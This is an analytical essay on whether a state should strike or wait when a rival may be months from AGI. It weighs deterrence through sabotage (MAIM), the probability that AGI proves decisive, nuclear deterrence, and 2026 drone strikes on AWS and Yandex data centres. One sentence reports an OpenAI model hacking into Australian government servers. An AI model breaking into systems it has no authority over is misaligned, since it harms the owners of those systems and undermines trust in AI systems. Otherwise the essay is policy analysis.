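# Strike or wait: how uncertainty about AGI affects the decision to attack a rival's AI project

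## What choice would a leader face, and what is the argument for delay?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. No one knows how much power it would give the first state to build it. Some strategists expect so much that a government might use force to stop a rival that was close to building it. Since 2025, researchers at several American policy institutes have tried to work out what such an attack would achieve, what harm it might cause and whether any leader would order one. Most of them write about the United States and China.

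An intelligence agency might tell a national leader that a rival's AI project may be six months from AGI. The evidence is indirect: chip purchases, a new data centre's electricity use, and talk among engineers who disagree with one another. One adviser thinks the rival will dominate the world within a few years unless someone stops the project. A second has heard the same forecast before and doubts that the agency can tell how close the project is. A third accepts the date but expects AGI to be very good software that the rival will take a decade to learn how to use. A general can damage the data centre but cannot promise anything about how the rival would respond. The leader can order the attack or ask for better evidence in a month.

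Policymakers already rehearse similar crises. The *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* at RAND, a large American research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one set, in which participants work through an acute national security crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He recommends that officials run a scenario exercise to work out when and how Washington might step in against a Chinese AGI project, and he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In the press, Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider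 Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to think about bombing Chinese data centres, which goes further than Stokes's recommendation. The French site Developpez.com put Stokes's warning about strikes at the top of *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

The six-month warning is still hypothetical in December 2026, but it no longer sounds outlandish. In September, a run of incidents and new warnings about AI that improves itself led the heads of rival AI companies to call for restraint. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubted that a slowdown would follow, because the companies have incentives not to slow down. According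 to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China in advanced models by "months". That article is a hostile Chinese-language account that draws on the South China Morning Post. If the estimate is right, China's leader currently has more reason to fear losing the race than the American president does, although much of the American debate imagines the decision being made in Washington.

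### What "months from AGI" could mean

The phrase in the intelligence report is less definite than it sounds. Stokes takes AGI to mean human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose work is behind much of the present argument about sabotage, set a higher bar for *superintelligence*, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines it more narrowly, as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. The narrower definition is probably more useful to a leader who fears a rival's AI, because a system could write poor novels and still be the best in the world at breaking into military networks.

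The leader, though, fears a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can no longer effectively resist the state that holds it. If an agency reports that a rival is "months from AGI", the rival may still be further from superintelligence, and further still from a decisive advantage. It would have to build AGI, probably improve it well beyond human level, and then turn it into power. Stokes stresses the last step. A state with AGI would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

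It is also unclear whether anyone would notice when a rival achieves AGI. Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. The leader in the example seems to be in the second phase. But Stokes adds that the phases might blur if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, in which case the agency would have no clear point at which to report that the rival has it.

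An attack on the data centre would be a *preventive attack*, one meant to stop a future shift in power. A *preemptive attack* responds to an imminent assault. Bombing missiles while the enemy is fuelling them is preemptive, whereas bombing the factory years earlier to keep the balance of power from shifting is preventive. The rival in the example has no assault under way and may not be planning one. Its leaders may want AGI for economic growth, or because they fear the other side will get it first. The leader therefore has to base the case for attacking on what the rival could do later, without evidence of an imminent assault.

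Decision-makers face *risk* when they know the probabilities, as a casino does at roulette, and *ambiguity* when they don't. The leader's situation is clearly closer to ambiguity. If one adviser puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 5 per cent and another puts it at 50, there is no record of earlier AGI projects to show which adviser is better calibrated, and averaging their estimates would add no knowledge.

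### What the leader could do

Few people recommend doing nothing. The closest proposal, at least in leaving the rival's project alone, is "AGI Rideout", from *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The United States would make its own AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and keep its leaders' long-term options as wide as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it.

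Through diplomacy, a leader would ask the rival to hold back as well. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The two governments have at least begun to talk. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as Stokes notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. President Xi's visit to Washington in September gave them another chance to talk. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), thought the need for guard rails became especially clear on the second day of that visit, when news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

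Export controls can slow the project without the rival's consent by denying it chips and the tools to make them. Stokes wants the US government to ensure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. A government can tighten or lift controls as the evidence changes, but they are of little use against a project that already has its chips and is six months from completion.

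Espionage deserves more attention as an option. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. If that worked, the leader would only need to catch up before the rival could exploit its lead, instead of stopping the rival. According to 华侨网, Stokes concedes that for decades Washington and its intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to steal technological secrets.

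The next options count as attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a range from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation in which an AI model learns) to physical damage that disables the infrastructure. Covert operations have an advantage over an open strike on a data centre, because the victim may not know whom to blame or may prefer not to say.

"Delay" in this debate means postponing force. A leader who delays a strike can still use almost everything else on this list, and can use the time to do so. Arguments against delay are too easy if they compare a strike with doing nothing, which no serious adviser would propose.

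Hendrycks and colleagues think states would choose the more forceful options. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They described *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first. Under MAIM, no state would rush to build superintelligence, because it would expect the others to wreck the attempt. Rather than wait for a rival to use superintelligence against them, the three write, "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an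 essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, summarises the reasoning: a great power would treat a rival's far stronger AI as a national emergency and would not tolerate falling that far behind. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also gives advice, arguing that the United States must make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation" and should expand its capacity for cyberattack so that the threat is believable. Such a threat would be a weaker deterrent if everyone expected leaders to delay carrying it out.

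### The argument for delay

There is a simple reason to expect exactly that. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The costs of attacking are certain and immediate. Deaths, retaliation and perhaps a wider war follow from the order to attack.
2. The benefit of stopping AGI is speculative. It exists only if the project would have succeeded and if success would have done the attacker grave harm.
3. Waiting brings information. In a few months the agencies should know more about the project, and researchers should know more about what such systems can do.
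4. No one can undo an attack, whereas a leader who waits today can still attack tomorrow.
5. So leaders postpone.

The first two premises alone do not show that the leader should delay. Someone who accepted only those two would conclude that the leader should refuse to attack, or should attack if the stakes were high enough to outweigh the doubt. Adding premises 3 and 4 changes the refusal to a postponement. Both are needed, because waiting is useful only if the leader will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Together they describe the *option value of waiting*, the gain from keeping an irreversible choice open until one knows more.

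William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, made a version of the second premise in reply to Stokes. 华侨网 reports him as saying that it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China may or may not use them in future. But his warning about the costs fits poorly with premise 1, because even he, a firm opponent of striking, described the largest cost, a hot war between two nuclear powers, as a risk rather than a certainty.

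Premise 3 also depends on more than the passage of time. Stokes has urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others, to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify action against a Chinese project. The request is sensible but slightly alarming, because it suggests that they have not yet decided what to look for. A leader who asks for better intelligence in a month may therefore learn nothing new.

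The conclusion can mean either that postponing is the right decision or that leaders will postpone whether or not it is right. Waiting is good judgement when a fair weighing of the downsides, stakes and probabilities supports it. A *bias toward delay* is a tendency to postpone for longer than that weighing would justify. An outside observer couldn't tell the two apart for quite a while, because in both cases the leader listens to the briefing and doesn't order an attack.

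If the argument for delay is sound one week, it will very likely seem sound the next, because war would still do immediate harm and the intelligence agencies would still expect to know more soon. A leader and their advisers could therefore keep postponing an attack without ever deciding against it.

### The argument that waiting forfeits the chance

That is where the other side comes in. Its case also has steps:

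1. The rival's project keeps advancing while the leader waits.
2. At some point an attack would no longer stop it, perhaps because the rival has copied the finished system to places no one can find, or is using it to strengthen its defences.
3. The best evidence about what the system can do may arrive only near that point or after it.
4. If the system does give the rival a decisive advantage, the loss may be permanent, and no one can undo the waiting either.
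5. So a leader who postpones until the evidence is good may forfeit the chance to act.

This is an objection to premise 4 of the argument for delay, that a leader who waits today can still attack tomorrow. The premise is true on most days, but one day it will stop being true, and the leader may not know which day that is. Someone can find this objection persuasive while accepting that war is destructive and that the benefit is speculative. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect rivals to feel tempted to act before they lose the chance.

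Taken by itself, the argument for attacking would justify too many attacks. Its first three steps were true of every large AI project years ago, when an attack would have been absurd, and will be true of many projects that come to nothing. The argument also assumes that an attack would have a lasting effect. If the rival can rebuild in a year, angrier and better hidden, the leader has gone to war for only a short delay. So the dispute is about how likely the project is to be decisive, how well an attack would work, how much the leader would learn by waiting, and whether an attack would still be possible afterward.

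The advisers are uncertain about all of these, and their uncertainty could favour either striking or waiting. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on geopolitical risks in a race to AGI, classifies what states might do when a rival seems about to win, concentrating on preventive action. It draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation to identify what would sway a leader. According to its abstract, not knowing what AGI will be like might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is.

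Both effects are real, and the six-month warning shows them. On proximity, "may be six months" could turn out to mean two months or thirty. Sending everyone away for a month would use up little of the available time if it means thirty, but half of it if it means two. An adviser who has watched earlier deadlines slip would see this vagueness as a reason to relax, while one who thinks the agency usually finds out late would see it as a reason to hurry.

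The decision also depends on how much power a leader thinks AGI would give the rival. A leader who focuses on the most likely outcome may expect the rival to gain a stronger economy and some new weapons, and conclude that preventing this is not worth a war with a nuclear power. But if the worst outcome is a rival that no one can ever again resist, a leader may feel that even a small chance of it is too great a risk to accept. The newsletter Import AI quotes a finding from another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

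## How uncertain is it that a rival's AGI would be decisive?

Whether a rival's AGI would be decisive depends on several separate uncertainties. The project may fail, or it may succeed and leave the rival only slightly ahead. A large lead may disappear before the rival can use it, or may bring little military or political power. A rival that did gain overwhelming power might not use it against anyone.

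*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the similar doubts of a government that fears American AI. Such a government might not be sure that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. It might also expect to catch up later. Patell and Guest see these doubts as an opportunity, because modest reassurance may be enough to keep a government that already has them from attacking.

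### Multiplying the probabilities

An adviser could estimate *p*, the probability that the project is decisive, by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying. Suppose the adviser gives the project a 70 per cent chance of producing AGI, then a 50 per cent chance of a large lead, a 60 per cent chance that the lead lasts, and a 50 per cent chance that the rival can convert it into power. Then *p* = 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.105, or about one in ten. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that the rival would use its power aggressively, the outcome that the leader fears has a probability of 0.063, or about one in sixteen, even though the adviser gave every step at least a 50 per cent chance.

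Nobody can make any of the five estimates to within ten percentage points, and errors of that size change the result substantially. Adding ten points to each estimate raises the result from 6 to 14 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2 per cent.

A worse problem is that advisers who consider the steps separately will probably multiply the wrong probabilities. Each probability should be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened, so "the chance of a large lead" should mean the chance once the project has succeeded, in the kind of world where such projects succeed. The error can be large, because one fact could raise or lower several of the probabilities together. The obvious example is whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. The table gives made-up numbers for an adviser who thinks there is a 50% chance that it can.

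| Step | Separate estimate | If AI greatly speeds up AI research | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project produces AGI | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| The rival gains a large lead | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| The lead lasts | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| The lead converts into power | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| All four, multiplied | 10.5% | 58.3% | 0.3% |

Each separate estimate is the average of the two numbers to its right. But p is the average of 58.3 and 0.3 per cent, or about 29 per cent, nearly three times what the adviser gets by multiplying the separate estimates. With the same 60 per cent chance of aggression, the chance of the feared outcome rises from 6 to 18 per cent, although the adviser is no more pessimistic about any one step. Almost all of that 18 per cent comes from the case in which AI speeds up AI research. Two sensible advisers could therefore put p at 5 and 50 per cent while disagreeing about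 little except how likely that case is.

Other connections make p lower than multiplying separate estimates would suggest. If AGI turns out to be easy to build, for example, the rival's project is more likely to succeed, but so is everyone else's, and any lead will be short.

People also tend to pick up these beliefs as a set. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a distinct group of ideas about AGI that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, as senior Biden administration officials grew more worried about AGI. An official who learned the ideas together may never have considered how likely each one was to be true. In the crisis exercises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND, participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the usual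 government processes, in which someone might have asked how likely each belief was to be true.

### Can a small lead become a large one?

Much of the work of improving AI is writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Many copies of an AGI could do most of this at once. Suppose two states are six months apart, and the first to build AGI can then do research four times as fast. By the time the second state has its own AGI, the first has done work that would once have taken two years, so the gap between their systems is four times as large as it was. If the better systems speed up research further, the gap keeps growing.

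The case that AGI would be decisive rests mainly on this compounding, which Patell and Guest mention as one reason the United States might acquire very powerful AI well before anyone else. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls it reasonable to predict that automated research will soon widen the American lead rapidly, but notes that Chinese developers are pursuing self-improvement too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they suggest that a state with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison is awkward because smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped Cortés.

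Sceptics answer that leads in AI have been short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. It also disputes that the race has a finish line, because AI improves continuously and in many directions, and competitors copy what works. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* adds that a state can break away from its competitors only through a breakthrough it can defend. It finds no sign of one, and notes that Chinese labs follow within months at a fraction of the cost.

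The record of fast following is evidence, but it comes from a period when companies sold access to their best systems soon after building them. A state that kept its best system for its own research would leave its competitors much less to copy. A narrow gap could also still be decisive if research speeds up, because at four times the pace a lead of two or three months is worth eight to twelve months of ordinary progress. The AI Frontiers essay, published in June 2026, reported growing doubt, even among optimistic researchers, that AI would take off by improving itself. That doubt is less convincing after the autumn's warnings. Chinese developers now discuss the idea openly, and the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

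A rival's chip supply limits how much it can gain from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. If export controls have kept the rival short of chips, it can run fewer copies of its AGI and fewer experiments, so its research will speed up less. A Chinese breakthrough might then be less dangerous to Washington than an equal American breakthrough would be to Beijing.

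### Would nuclear weapons still protect the leader?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even a very large lead might not be decisive against a nuclear power. He says nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. So even a rival that had used AGI to make its economy many times larger could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. Coercion would be difficult too, because Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction rather than to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, as in conventional war. In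 the auction, each side bids by accepting risk, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one.

To escape this, the rival would have to destroy the other side's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and nobody can rehearse it. The multiplication problem applies here on a larger scale. If a thousand independent steps each work 999 times in 1,000, the chance that all of them work is only about 37 per cent. Fearon allows that such a strike could tolerate a few failures, but he doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success without any real test. A defender can also use decoys to make the strike harder. Missile defence faces similar problems, and nuclear weapons can be delivered by other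 means than missiles.

In part of the chapter, Fearon imagines an exchange of threats and responses. If AGI might hack into nuclear command systems, a state can cut them off from outside networks. If AGI might instead brainwash the people who run those systems, or the country's leaders, Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. He objects that people who credit AGI with every power physics permits can always imagine a threat with no answer. On that premise, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary.

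Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident that defenders would keep up. They think AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, and that some of the most destabilising inventions may be ones nobody has imagined yet. They call the resulting position a *strategic monopoly* and distinguish it from *subnuclear dominance*, in which a state can subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds.

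Fearon's concessions bring the two positions closer than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against an adversary that left its forces unchanged, but he expects the adversary to take countermeasures, at a speed that depends on its politics and organisations. He also accepts that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military communications could greatly help conventional operations in the short run. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Fearon has good reason to expect defenders to have time, because even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production lines and trained forces before it threatens anyone. But if AGI also shortened that delay, a state that had neglected its nuclear forces might be vulnerable.

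Fearon's argument should lower p considerably for a leader in Washington or Beijing, but only a little for the leader of a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a committed nuclear ally. It does less to rule out subnuclear dominance, in which a rival that could not conquer the United States or China might still defeat them in conflicts over smaller interests. A leader could find that hard to accept, but the rival's advantage would not be decisive, because a nuclear power could still resist over the things it cared about most. The leader should count subnuclear dominance as a smaller but more probable loss, and should not raise the estimate for the worst case because of it.

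### Turning capability into power

A state with AGI would still have to use it to win conflicts below the nuclear level. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the military gains from being first are easy to overstate. War rewards unpredictability, so competent commanders avoid patterns that a cleverer enemy could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect intelligence wins no more often than anyone else against an opponent who chooses at random. Weisiger's own example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about the main line of attack and could have ended with the German army cut off. Even the best plan an AGI might have found would still have been a gamble.

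The advantage of speed is also limited. In Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even netting, and any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target. A military that relied on AGI would need a constant supply of new machines to replace its losses. Weisiger also points out that many of the benefits of fast AI will arrive before AGI, so an advanced opponent without AGI would not be helpless.

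These examples come from contests between opponents who adapt at roughly the same speed. If one side's research ran several times faster, its new weapons might arrive before the other side had found an answer to the old ones. The argument about unpredictability is also weaker than it looks. Playing at random protects someone in rock-paper-scissors because both players have the same moves. Against an opponent with better moves, random play may only limit the losses, and AGI might provide both better weapons and better decisions about how to use existing ones. Weisiger's argument about politics is stronger. A lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan, and faster weapons would not have fixed that.

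Stokes's CNAS report raises doubts beyond the battlefield about whether a state could convert AGI into power. Stokes describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power and considers the limits as well as the gains of each. One is large-scale loss of control over the AI, which could leave the state that built it worse off. Most of the others depend on whether a state can use AGI at a reasonable cost. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, so his argument does not address whether a rival's project will succeed.

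Someone who expects AGI to be decisive could answer that the AGI would do the converting. Hendrycks and colleagues expect large numbers of AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, in effect turning capital into labour. A state could assign some of these agents to find profitable uses and cut costs. This argument is persuasive for software, and probably for much of engineering, but less so where many people have to change what they do. Fearon observes that adopting a new weapon takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and keep information from one another, and he doubts that intelligence alone removes the conflict. He thinks AGI's most important military effect may be to favour whichever state uses it to transform its defence industry, and that this would depend more on government and society than on the AI.

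### What does the rival want?

The last doubt, about aggression, is hard to separate from the others. A state's present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive advantage, because it now acts under constraints that the advantage would remove. Patell and Guest add that its intentions may change as dominance comes within reach, either because new leaders take over or the old ones change their minds. Even a sincere promise of restraint might not last. They also think some reasons for restraint would remain, since a state could prefer growing rich and admired to ruling as a tyrant. A leader might reasonably put the chance of aggression at 60 per cent if the rival's advantage were modest, yet have no idea of the chance if it were overwhelming.

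It is also unclear to what extent China, the rival in most of this debate, is trying to build AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Other analysts are divided on whether China is racing to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as pursuing different goals from their American competitors, and The Wire China found no sign of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, most experts agree that China is not racing. China's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent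 by 2030, and does not focus on the frontier. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". But the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort, acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector, where there might well be a secret project.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is spreading AI through its economy and pursuing breakthroughs together, with each supporting the other, rather than putting applications first. CSET's *China’s Embodied AI* also says that China has both goals, but it describes a different route to AGI, through systems that learn by interacting with physical and virtual environments. An American agency that watched only for large language models might miss progress on such systems.

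The newest evidence suggests Chinese thinking is changing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may be building towards AGI without expecting the overwhelming lead that American strategists fear, though they could still gain that lead by accident.

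All this makes China less likely to reach AGI first, but it does not lower every estimate in the chain. A country that has spent years putting AI into its factories and offices should be better at converting AGI into power. According to ChinaTalk, China appears to be ahead in spreading AI through its economy. An adviser who cites China's emphasis on adoption as a reason for calm should therefore lower the estimate that China succeeds and raise the estimate that it converts AGI into power.

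A leader in Beijing would have less doubt about the other side's aim. Patell and Guest note that several American developers say openly that they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. These companies are private, but that may not reassure anyone. When DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power, even though DeepMind is a company based in Britain. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A Chinese leader who takes American companies' announcements literally could arrive at a much higher p than an American leader looking at China, even if neither country is close to a decisive advantage.

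## Are the costs of attacking as certain as the argument assumes?

The argument for delay assumes that the benefit of attacking is uncertain while the cost, *C*, is certain and immediate. An open strike is indeed sure to have some cost. But the cost people fear most, a war between nuclear powers, might never come, and the leader deciding whether to strike knows as little about its probability as about the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

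### The certain part and the rest

An open strike in peacetime would break the rule against attacking a country that has not attacked first. Allies would object, and the attacker would find it harder to complain when another government did the same. The target would also very likely retaliate in some way, because a government that did nothing after a foreign power bombed its territory would look weak at home and might invite another attack. If the two countries were the United States and China, markets would probably fall and trade would suffer even if neither side fired again.

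These costs are nearly certain, but not all immediate. The rival can choose when and where to retaliate. Breaking the rule might do the attacker no harm for years, until someone cites the precedent to justify bombing the attacker's own data centres.

Nobody can say in advance how far the rival would escalate or how long a war would last. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has nearly certain costs of 5 units, a 20 per cent chance of leading to a conventional war costing 100 units, and a 1 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war costing 5,000. The expected cost is then *C* = 5 + (0.2 × 100) + (0.01 × 5,000) = 75. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.2 per cent, *C* falls to 35, and if it is 3 per cent, *C* rises to 175. No adviser could prove which of these small probabilities was right, yet the expected cost is five times as high at 3 per cent as at 0.2 per cent.

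So premise 1 of the argument for delay is wrong as stated, but this does little to strengthen the case for attacking. Only 5 of the 75 units are certain, and a leader who counted nothing else would badly underestimate the cost. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical case against the race, lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, with "catastrophic" meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A small chance of such a catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the calculation, so the leader has to compare one small chance of disaster with another.

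It is also uncertain how long an attack would delay the rival. The probability that an attack works, *e*, has to account for the rival's ability to rebuild as well as whether the bombs hit the building. If a strike with an expected cost of 75 units delays the project by two years, each month of delay costs about 3 units. If the rival recovers in three months, each month costs 25 units, and the leader soon has to decide whether to strike again. Each new strike would bring a further chance of escalation.

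### Data centres under attack in 2026

Until this year there was almost no evidence about what happens when a state attacks data centres. There is now some from two wars.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider as large as AWS.

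AWS reported structural damage and loss of power (Fortune, *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Two of the three zones of AWS's UAE operations went offline. The outages affected banks and payment services (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

In September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

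Amazon and the UAE responded by trying to limit their exposure. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering putting data centres underground. The Emirati authorities were also reportedly reviewing plans for Stargate UAE, a vast AI campus that Iran had threatened. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

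The exchange between Russia and Ukraine began with Russian attacks. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* that Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres and equipment belonging to the country's main telecoms companies. One strike, on 23 September, cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow claimed the data centres were supporting Ukraine's armed forces.

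Ukraine responded by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine, among other services. On the night of 7 October drones started a fire at its data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, and the site shut down. A day later drones disabled part of its Kaluga site, and over the following weekend they shut down a third site, in Vladimir. Yandex has only six data centres in Russia. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) notes that Ukraine had not previously made data centres part of its air campaign. *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the campaign then spread to a data centre owned by Sber, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte.

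Russians had trouble with email, payments, taxis and food deliveries, and some of Yandex's voice assistants stopped working. ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reported that the Vladimir strike also left people in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, which were not targets, unable to order taxis or use banking services. But Yandex said nobody was hurt at Kaluga or Vladimir, so even deaths, which the argument for delay counts as a certain cost, are not quite certain when the target is a building full of machines.

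Russia seemed to retaliate quickly, but it had been bombing data centres since September, so its new strikes may not have been a response to Ukraine's. On 10 October it struck a data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv, according to Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026). President Zelensky had justified the Ukrainian attacks by saying "We always respond in kind." Five days after the 10 October strikes, President Putin said of the Ukrainians, "They started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) took this as a warning that Russia was retaliating for attacks on its data centres, while Meduza thought it unclear which side's strikes on data centres he meant. The Russian government also began discussing how to protect the sites.

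### Did the strikes set back Russian AI?

The three Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train AI models. They are therefore the closest match so far to the target in the six-month warning, though still a poor one.

Early estimates of the damage were severe. On 12 October, Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) reported an estimate from the Russian IT market that replacing the destroyed equipment could take up to six months. Three days later, in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), four computing specialists were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. They reasoned that because the cooling system draws in outside air, the fans could have pulled in soot even if the flames never reached the supercomputers.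 Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. Cleaning the machines might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years, because Russia has trouble buying them.

On 26 October, Yandex said that the strikes had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it was installing all of them at new sites. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) adds, citing a source close to the company, that the three do not depend on one another and so can run at separate sites.

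Yandex has reason to play down its losses, and the specialists were relying on general knowledge of how smoke damages circuit boards. The truth may lie between the two accounts. Nearly three weeks after the first strike, public estimates of the setback still ranged from years to the time needed to move some computers. Ukraine's intelligence services may know more, but a leader who had gone to war to stop an AGI project would need a much better estimate, and quickly. Officials had a similar dispute in 2025 over the damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

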